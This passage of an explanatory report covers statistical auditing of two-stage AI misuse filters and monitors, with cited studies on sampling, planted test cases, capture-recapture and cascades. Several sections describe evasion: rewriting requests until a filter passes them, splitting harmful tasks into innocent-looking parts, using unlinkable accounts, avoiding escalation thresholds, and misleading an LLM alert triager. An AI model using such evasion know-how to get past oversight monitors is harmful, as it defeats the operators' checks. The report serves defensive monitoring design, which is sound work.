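To turn finds from groups with different sampling rates into one estimate, the auditors use *inverse-probability weighting*:

estimated misses = Σ 1/*π*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the harmful exchanges they found and *π*ᵢ is the chance that exchange *i* had of entering the sample. An exchange in the top group had a chance of 3,000 in 9,450, so it counts as 3.15. Each harmful exchange enters the sample with probability *π* and then counts 1/*π* times, so on average it contributes exactly one. Over many audits, the estimates would therefore average ten, the true number.

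A single audit will usually give an estimate below the average of ten. About 39 audits in 40 would find nothing outside the top group, and their estimates would average seven. The fortieth would find something in one of the other groups, which would add 85 or 850 to its estimate. An operator who sees an estimate of six for several months and then one of 857 might think the last one was a mistake, but these large values bring the average up to ten.

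If the auditors skipped the bottom group because the filter was so sure of it, their estimates would average nine even if that group contained 1,000 harmful exchanges. Repeating the audit wouldn't reveal those exchanges, because they would have no chance of being selected. Every exchange therefore needs some chance of selection, even a small one.

Pinterest has used this method every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company draws each item with a probability proportional to

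views × (risk score + *ε*).

The risk score comes from Pinterest's own enforcement models. The small constant *ε* gives items with scores near zero a chance of being sampled, and new items not yet scored get the day's median. Across three kinds of violation, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as much violating content as samples drawn by views alone. A language model labels the samples, and people check some of its labels.

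Because the estimate corrects for each item's chance of selection, a poor risk score makes it less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues badly degraded the score in a simulation, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate moved by less than 0.3%. Relying too heavily on the score also reduces precision. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

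Large weights magnify reviewers' mistakes too. If a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless exchange as harmful, that adds three misses to the estimate if the exchange comes from the top group and 850 if it comes from the bottom. When Pinterest's figures move enough to set off an alert, its experts recheck the items marked as harmful that most affect the estimate.

### How to divide the reviews

The split of 3,000, 1,000 and 1,000 is good for finding harmful exchanges. A different split gives a more precise estimate of how many there are. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives each group a number of reviews proportional to

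*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *N* is the group's size and *p* is the share of it that is harmful. The square root measures how much the answer varies from one item to the next. A large group deserves more reviews, and so does a group in which the answer is hard to predict.

When harm is rare, the expression is close to the square root of the product of the group's size and its number of harmful exchanges. That is about 257 for the top group, 412 for the middle and 922 for the bottom. The bottom group should therefore get 58% of the reviews, although it contains only one of the ten misses. The table compares the three designs. The standard error is roughly how far a typical estimate would be from the true figure of ten.

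| Design | Reviews (top, middle, bottom) | Expected finds | Standard error | Misses still possible in the bottom group after no finds there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 50, 450, 4,500 | 0.05 | 43 | 567 |
| Weighted towards high scores | 3,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 2.2 | 32 | 2,550 |
| Neyman allocation | 808, 1,295, 2,897 | 0.6 | 22 | 881 |

Neyman allocation gives a standard error of 22, which is half that of the random sample but still more than twice the ten misses the auditors are trying to estimate. They can't estimate so few misses well with 5,000 reviews, however they divide them. An operator with this budget has to decide whether it mainly wants examples of misses or an upper bound on their number.

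Neyman allocation also requires knowing how many harmful exchanges each group contains, which is what the audit is supposed to find out. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) addresses this with a pilot. Reviewers label a fixed number of items from each group, then use the results to divide the remaining reviews. The paper tests this on 1.7 million news comments, using a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. The filter was 95% accurate, because most comments are harmless, but it caught only 33% of the harmful ones. Grouping the comments by a classifier's score saved up to half of the labels needed to estimate what the filter had missed.

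But 4.1% of the comments that got past that filter were toxic, a rate almost 4,000 times as high as in the chat service's passed traffic. In the chat service, a pilot of 100 reviews per group would find no harmful items in any group more than 90% of the time. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each group's pilot so that no group looks completely free of harm. If the pilot found nothing, all three groups would then appear to have the same rate, and the formula would divide the reviews by group size alone, as a completely random sample would.

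### Looking for confident mistakes

The filter's own score is a poor guide to its confident mistakes, so the auditors could use a second, differently built detector to group exchanges. Webber notes that when several searches cover one collection, the overlaps between their results form natural groups for sampling. Here, the useful group is the exchanges that the filter passed and the second detector flags.

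Suppose the second detector flags 2,000 of the 945,000 passed exchanges, including six of the ten harmful ones. The auditors can read all 2,000, finding six misses instead of two, and spend the other 3,000 reviews on a random sample of the rest. If they find no misses in that sample, the upper limit on misses among the remaining exchanges is 943, well below 2,550. The operator has to run the second detector on every passed exchange, but it can do that overnight, so the detector can be too slow to use while a customer waits. If the detector is this good and also fast, it belongs in the first stage.

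Sandoval and Topcu (2026) test a related idea in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. They predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal activations, using a separate small probe for each verdict because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Each probe estimates the chance that its verdict is wrong, and the system reverses the verdict if that chance is above 50%.

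They tested this on three safety classifiers and two public datasets, using a language model's judgments under a written policy as the ground truth. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had passed. The share of harmless items blocked also fell in three of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, but rose by up to seven percentage points in the other three. In all 60 comparisons, separate probes for each verdict matched the policy more often than a single probe for both.

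A probe that received only the classifier's score caught far fewer of the missed items. Sandoval and Topcu explain that the classifier confidently rated these items safe, so their scores carry little information about the mistake. This is good evidence for choosing audit samples by something other than the filter's score. However, the approach requires access to the classifier's internals and labelled examples of mistakes to train the probe.

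They also used the probes to decide when to audit. In each test, they gradually added a new category of harm to recorded traffic, up to 30% of the total. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic, and gave 14 false alarms in 90 runs on clean traffic. In a separate experiment, an alarm led to an audit of 300 newly labelled items, with up to three more audits if needed. Retraining the probes on those labels brought the system back to within five percentage points of its earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 labels. Recall improved in only 44 of those 79, and the median change was 1.4 points. Many of the repairs therefore did little more than confirm that the system was still good enough.

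Such small audits worked because the new material was so common. In the chat service, 300 random passed exchanges would contain, on average, 0.003 harmful ones. The monitor also missed some changes. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories one after another, the last category set off no alarm in two of their five sequences. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether the new material was doing harm. An operator who relies on alarms therefore still needs some audits on a fixed schedule.

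### Using the second stage as an auditor

A simpler option is to send a random 1% of passed exchanges to the second stage. That is 9,450 exchanges a month on top of the usual 55,000, or about 17% more work. (It may also discourage people who are trying to get past the filter, since no exchange is certain to escape review.)

The sample would include one of the ten harmful exchanges about one month in ten, and the second stage might then clear it. This makes the sample nearly useless for counting ordinary misses, but it is much better for detecting a large failure. If a new trick got 1,000 harmful exchanges a month past the first stage, about ten would reach the second stage, and an operator used to seeing none would notice even if the second stage caught only half. But if the trick also gets past the second stage, the operator will see nothing, so people should read a few of the exchanges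 that the second stage clears.

### Planted cases and later rescans

Because harmful exchanges are rare, an operator can plant its own. Suppose it adds 100 invented harmful exchanges to a month's traffic and the first stage escalates 90. The 95% interval for the filter's recall on such cases is 82% to 95%, far narrower than any audit of 5,000 real exchanges could give. The operator can also follow each planted case through the second stage and see whether anyone acts on the result.

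Planted cases are especially good at revealing that something is broken. A planted dangerous request sent through the platforms that Anthropic's contractors used would not have been blocked, which would have shown that the blocking classifiers were off there. To work, a planted case has to take the same route as a real user's request, and second-stage reviewers must not be able to recognise it. The operator also needs a private list of the planted cases to keep them out of its misuse statistics and training data.

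Planted cases, like OpenAI's synthetic test examples, reveal only weaknesses that somebody has imagined. The interval from 82% to 95% doesn't account for any other weaknesses. Past misses make better test cases than purely invented ones, which is another reason to look for near misses.

Operators can also search old traffic again when they know more. After learning of a new jailbreak, they can look for earlier uses of it in stored exchanges. After suspending an account for misuse, they can read that user's earlier requests. They can also run next year's classifier on this year's traffic. This gives only a minimum number of misses, because the new classifier will miss some too. Running the current second stage on a month of passed exchanges would take about 17 times its normal monthly compute, so most operators would rescan only a sample or use a method that needs less compute.

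### Estimating the total from two detectors

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two incomplete searches to estimate what both missed. Ecologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch some more later. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish. For two detectors, the formula is

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*,

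where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of harmful exchanges that each detector finds and *m* is the number that both find. Reviewers have to confirm the finds first, since false positives would distort all three numbers.

In the chat service, the first stage escalates 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges. Suppose a second detector, run on all traffic, finds 80 of them. If the detectors' errors are independent, both should catch about 72 of the same exchanges, and the formula gives an estimated total of 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100. The standard error is less than two, compared with 22 for the best audit in the table above.

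That precision depends on the detectors making independent errors, which they rarely do. If they tend to miss the same exchanges, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too small. For example, if 78 of the 80 exchanges found by the second detector are among the first stage's 90, the formula gives a total of 92, so the first stage appears to have missed only two. If all 80 are, it gives a total of 90 and no misses. An exchange that neither detector could recognise, perhaps because it is in code, doesn't affect the estimate. If the detectors tend to catch different exchanges, the estimate is too high.

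Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows how large the bias can be. Of the 1,053 planted commands, auto mode blocked 937, the testers refused 143, and 137 were both blocked and refused. The formula gives a total of 978, which implies that auto mode missed 41 commands, but it missed 116. Even the upper end of a 95% interval, about 1,030, is below the true total.

OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' reports was an informal version of capture-recapture, with the same weakness. Shared blind spots usually make the estimate of missed cases too low. A high estimate is therefore still a useful warning, because the true number is probably at least that high. If the estimate is low, the reason may only be that the two detectors tend to miss the same cases.

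### Simulating rare failures

Bridges and buildings collapse too rarely for engineers to estimate the chance of failure by counting collapses. Engineers instead use *subset simulation*, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common steps. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to AI systems.

Their method scores each input by how close its internal representation is to those of known failures. It draws, say, 20,000 inputs and finds the score that only a tenth of them exceed. It then generates 20,000 new inputs above that score and repeats the process until it reaches inputs that count as failures. Five steps, each keeping a tenth of the inputs, give a probability of one in 100,000, close to the elusion rate in the chat service. Estimating such a probability to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 inputs this way, compared with ten million by ordinary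 random sampling.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks, using the internal activations of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. They simulated a population of users in which at least one in 1,000 was trying to break the rules. Their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the real error could be much larger.

The method suits a developer who wants to estimate a failure rate before release and has a realistic simulation of its users. It doesn't replace an audit of real traffic, because it has to generate new inputs above each cut-off score, and an auditor can't generate more of last month's conversations.

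It also depends on the failures the developer already knows about. For jailbreaks, the last step is

chance of failure = chance of a high score × precision ÷ recall,

where precision and recall describe how well a high score picks out real failures. Wang and colleagues measure both on labelled examples. If real users have found a kind of jailbreak that is missing from those examples, the true recall is lower than the measured one, and the estimated failure rate will be too low.

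### Privacy and data that nobody kept

Of the 5,000 exchanges in the audit weighted towards high scores, about 4,998 would be harmless. Many would be private conversations about someone's health, job or marriage that the filter had not flagged. Meta leaves private messages on Messenger and Instagram out of its prevalence figures, but a chat service has only private conversations to sample.

A language model could read the sample first, with people reading only what it flags and a small random share of the rest. This would greatly reduce how much strangers read. Pinterest works roughly this way, and its system can label more than a million items a day. Pinterest also limits who can see the samples and how long it keeps them, and it doesn't use the labels to act against posts or users. An operator looking for weapons requests could hardly promise to ignore one it found, so it should tell users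 in advance what an audit might lead to.

Some exchanges are deleted before anyone can audit them, such as those of customers with zero-data-retention agreements. The operator could select some at random as they happen, have a strong model judge them immediately, and keep only the verdict, the first-stage score and the probability of selection. It could then count misses, but nobody could check a verdict later. If the agreement rules out even this, the traffic has no chance of selection. Weighting other customers' exchanges can't make up for that, because customers who insist on keeping no records may use the model very differently from everyone else.

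### How often to repeat an audit

Pinterest draws a new sample every day and averages the results over a week. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can reliably detect a week-to-week change of about 5% to 6.5% in the level of a violation. A chat service looking for much rarer harms would have to combine results over far longer periods.

If its auditors repeat the 5,000-review audit every month for a year, they will read 12,000 exchanges from the bottom group. If they find no misses, the limit on misses there will fall from 2,550 a month to about 213. But 213 is an average over the year. If a new kind of misuse started in December, only December's 1,000 reviews could have found it, and the limit for that month would still be 2,550.

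Audits on a fixed schedule therefore work best for slow trends and lasting failures. Planted cases take little work, so an operator can run them every day and should rerun them whenever it changes the model, the filter or the kinds of input users can send. It also makes sense to move some of the next month's reviews to whatever has just changed. If users can now upload long documents, for example, those documents can form their own group, with enough reviews to show whether the filter still works on them.

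## Inputs chosen to pass the first stage

An audit of passed traffic estimates how often the first stage misses the harmful requests that people happened to send. It puts no upper bound on how often someone can succeed by rewriting a request until it passes. In the chat service, the first stage passes ten of 100 harmful exchanges. If every new version of a request had an independent 10% chance of passing, an attacker would have more than a 50% chance of success with seven versions and a 90% chance with 22. A real attacker may need more, because a filter that catches one version will often catch similar ones. But once a version passes, the attacker can use the same approach again, and the miss rate for those requests may be close to 100%.

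A harmful request succeeds if either stage clears it, so an attacker only has to get past the first. Suppose that one version of a request in 50 gets past the first stage, and that one in 5,000 would get past the second. If the second stage read everything, an attacker would need about 5,000 versions on average. In the two-stage system, about 50 are enough. A filter that lowers recall by only a few points on ordinary traffic can therefore cut the number of versions an attacker has to try by a factor of 100. If several filters run in parallel and any flag triggers escalation, one request has to get past all of them. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, showed that deliberately chosen inputs can make cascades of language models less accurate and more expensive to run.

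### Robust classifiers in an unreliable cascade

A system can be vulnerable to manipulation even if each of its stages resists it when tested separately. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved this in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, including for tests that are mathematically perfect.

They studied classifiers that can issue a certificate with a label. The certificate guarantees that no small change to the input would change the label. Formally, a classifier *F* is robust at an input *x* if *F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every *x*′ within a fixed distance *ε* of *x*. A classifier is *sound* if all its certificates are true. The cascade runs its classifiers in a fixed order and adopts the label and certificate of the first one that issues a certificate. If none does, it uses the last classifier's label.

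The theorem states that a cascade of sound classifiers need not be sound. The proof is a counterexample, which looks like this in a monitor's terms:

| | Request *x* | Slightly changed request *x*′ |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | Harmless, no certificate | Harmless, certified |
| Second classifier | Harmful, certified | Harmful, no certificate |
| Cascade | Harmful, certified | Harmless, certified |

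Both classifiers' certificates are true. The first classifier labels everything near *x*′ "harmless", and the second labels everything near *x* "harmful". But the cascade's certificate for *x* is false, because a small change to *x* moves the decision from the second classifier to the first, which labels the changed input "harmless".

Mangal and colleagues then attacked cascades of two to seven image classifiers that other researchers had built. On one set of handwritten digits, the cascade gave correct, certified labels for 96% of the test images, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. The best single classifier in that cascade had sound certificates for almost 96%, so adding the others had made the system far less robust to attack. The damage was smaller on a set of colour photographs, where a typical fall was from 57% to 50%.

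The theorem shows only that a cascade's guarantee can fail. It also covers only small changes to an input, whereas someone who rewrites a request can change all of it, and the monitors in use at AI companies have no certificates. The lesson that an operator has to test the stages together still applies. Mangal and colleagues also give a sound alternative, in which the classifiers vote. The system certifies the winning label only if that label's certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other label. But every classifier has to read every input, which removes the saving that justified a cascade.

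### Attacks lost between the logs and the analysts

Security teams have the same volume problem as chat services. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company of 200 people, with computer systems modelled on Google's published designs, and followed each simulated attack through three stages of review. Simple detectors read 422,509 logged events a day and produced 4,732 signals. A program then combined signals about the same person or device, producing 85 alerts. Finally, a language model closed the alerts it classified as harmless and left the rest for human analysts.

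The simulation planted text meant to mislead the model in 10% of the fields that attackers could write to, but no attacker adapted to the model's verdicts. Most of the attacks still disappeared:

| Point in the pipeline | Attacks remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the logs | 73 | – |
| Alerts sent to the language model | 39 | 34 |
| Alerts left for analysts | 22 to 27 | 12 to 17 |

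The ranges cover two versions of Google's Gemini. The model cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about three, which looks like a great success to the analysts, but it also removed 31–44% of the attacks it received. The earlier stages had already lost twice as many attacks as the model did, so even a perfect model would have raised recall only to 53%.

Canale got better results by improving the detection rules and limiting the model's authority in advance. In the revised system, a fixed policy sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close others only if it is at least 90% confident. Over three simulated periods, the detection stages found 127 of 209 attacks. The model could not catch the other 82 because they never became alerts. Of the 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided, and Gemini 4 missed none of the remaining 25. On three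 new periods, it missed four of 23.

In a separate test, an adaptive attacker saw only the verdicts and could try eight times. The attacker got the smaller Gemini model to close 56% of the attacks that the model had not already closed unprompted. When a fixed policy limited what the model could close, the figure was 30%.

The choice of attack matters even more. The revised system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of the types held back from tuning. Its overall recall of 61% averages these two rates, so it doesn't show how likely the system is to catch either a careless attacker or a well-informed one. An attacker who can choose the type of attack will prefer one that wasn't used in tuning.

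A first filter also missed many cases in a study of AI agents. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that a language model detected 81.5% of unsafe agent runs by itself, but 37.0% when simple rules decided which actions it would read. Tuning the rules and the model's instructions together raised detection to 72.8%, with less than a third of the original computation.

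### Attacks near the boundary

Some evidence suggests that attacks tend to get escalated. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage monitor for diffusion language models, which fill in a masked passage over a series of steps. A small probe scores every step. A step counts as a hesitation if its score is close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a prompt with too many hesitations goes to a larger probe. Otherwise the small probe's verdict stands.

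About 47% of the prompts in one public test set were adversarial, meaning they were written to evade safety classifiers. Among the escalated prompts, the share was 64–88%. Escalating uncertain cases therefore sent the larger probe a disproportionate number of likely attacks.

However, 38–46% of the prompts with no hesitation were also adversarial. For one of the four models tested, the published savings imply that the system escalated no more than about a quarter of all prompts. Even if 88% of the escalated prompts were adversarial, more than half of all adversarial prompts stayed with the small probe. The small probe may well have classified many of them correctly, but the larger probe could not correct any it got wrong.

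The pattern probably wouldn't hold against an attacker who knows the rule. The people who wrote the test prompts had no reason to avoid this probe's boundary. An attacker who stops at the first version that works may end up only just past it, but one who knows that borderline prompts go to the larger probe has a reason to keep revising. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid the larger probe by keeping the first probe's uncertainty low. This is harder for an outsider, who can't see the scores, but the prompts came from a fixed dataset, so the results don't show how much harder.

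### Requests split into harmless-looking parts

A request can also pass because it contains only part of a harmful task. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on 583 harmless conversations and 582 in which a user splits a harmful task into several innocent-looking requests to an AI agent. A language model wrote the agent's side. The table shows results for monitors allowed to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. A flag is well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the task.

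| What the monitor reads | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging only the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |

Reading the history cut the misses from about 22% to about 4%, which is a strong reason to use monitors that keep a history. Most of the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag from the first stage matters little if the second stage keeps watching. But if the second stage reads the conversation once, finds nothing wrong yet and clears it for good, it will miss the harm that comes later.

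A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it judges. Pramod and colleagues tested the same monitors on attacks that place the harmful instruction in a web page or email the agent reads. The monitor that looked for harmful intent across the whole conversation did little better than guessing, while the one that judged the agent's latest action was nearly perfect. The researchers caution that their results don't measure robustness to an intentional adversary, since the conversations were fixed before the monitors saw them.

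Keeping a full history for every user takes a lot of computing. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a design that needs less because it stores only each user's most suspicious prompts, even from different sessions, and judges them together. Unlike a window of recent requests, this store keeps an old warning sign even after the user sends many harmless messages. But a classifier chooses what to store by reading one prompt at a time, so it may leave out a prompt that is part of a harmful task but looks entirely harmless on its own.

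All these designs need to know which requests belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who use identities that the service can't connect. They proved that a useful defence is possible against a fixed attack with no retries, provided that ordinary users with similar requests return through recognisable accounts. With retries, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty against any defence that rarely blocks ordinary users. In their experiments, an attacker who learned from which requests the service allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who didn't adapt. None of the ten defences they tested stopped the attacks without blocking too many ordinary requests. *TwinGate* (2026) proposes a defence for such untraceable traffic that compares each request with the history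 of all users' requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues included an adapted version in their tests.

Their proofs cover a service that must allow or block each request immediately, so the attacker learns what works. A monitor that escalates silently and acts later reveals less. They also suggest linking identities more reliably and making new ones costly.

### Escalating at random

Sending a random share of passed requests to the second stage, which the previous section considered as a form of audit, also works against people who keep trying. If that share is *q* and the second stage catches a share *r* of the harmful requests it reads, the chance of catching at least one of *n* independent attempts is

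1 − (1 − *q* × *r*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 1% and *r* at 90%, each attempt has a 0.9% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of 200 attempts is 84%.

| Attempts that pass the first stage | Second-stage recall 90% | Second-stage recall 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 17% | 4% |
| 200 | 84% | 33% |
| 500 | 99% | 63% |

The last column uses the opening section's example of stages that make the same mistakes, where the second stage catches only two of the ten harmful exchanges the first stage passed. If the second stage can't recognise an attacker's approach at all, it won't catch it however many times the attacker tries.

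Random escalation also does almost nothing to stop someone who already has an approach that works and needs only one answer. That person has a 99% chance of getting the answer without review. The method is useful against people who have to experiment on the service itself or who need many answers.

Whether it deters them depends on what they lose when caught. With a 0.9% chance of being caught per attempt, an attempt is worthwhile unless the loss is at least about 110 times the gain from a success. Suspending an account that takes a minute to replace is a far smaller loss than that. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points to a long line of economic research on how to balance the chance of detection against the severity of the penalty. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) works out the best audit policies against people who respond strategically, but leaves open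 the case in which the audit makes mistakes, as a second stage does.

Heavier penalties can also tempt an operator to check less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". In the classic model, the inspector and the potential offender respond to each other, so a larger penalty leads to fewer inspections and the rate of violations doesn't change. An operator can avoid this by committing to a fixed rate of random escalation and keeping to it even after months without catching a violation.

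### Reviewing accounts and retraining filters

Catching one attempt is much more useful if it leads to a review of the whole account. If the second stage catches one of a user's 200 attempts, a reviewer who reads the rest of that user's requests can find the other 199, including any that succeeded.

Failed attempts are a warning sign too. In Canale's experiment, more than 80% of the adaptive attacker's attempts led the model to label the activity malicious, so an attacker who eventually succeeded would usually have left a record of failed attempts. Anthropic's production classifiers would refuse about 0.05% of real exchanges, so a user with 200 ordinary exchanges would average 0.1 refusals, and three or four would stand out. They wouldn't prove misuse, because a virologist might get that many in a week of legitimate work, which is a reason for a person to review the account before anyone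 suspends it. When an attacker spreads attempts across accounts that the operator can't connect, each account may show only one or two failures.

Reviewers' findings can then go into the next version of the filter. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of samples and tested it on samples from the following eleven months. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The classifier detected 70–96% of these samples, compared with 97–99% of those from familiar families. Retraining every month kept overall detection at 96% or higher.

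Retraining can also make a filter worse. Canale took a small language model that wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack and trained it further with rewards for correct verdicts. Across six training runs, the share wrongly closed rose to between 43% and 86%. An operator should therefore test each new version on types of attack left out of its training. The training data also needs examples from audits and random escalation, because a filter that learns only from what its predecessor escalated will probably miss the same attacks.

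Regular retraining also helps against a persistent attacker, because an approach that worked last month may stop working. Finding a new one takes more attempts, any of which random escalation might catch.
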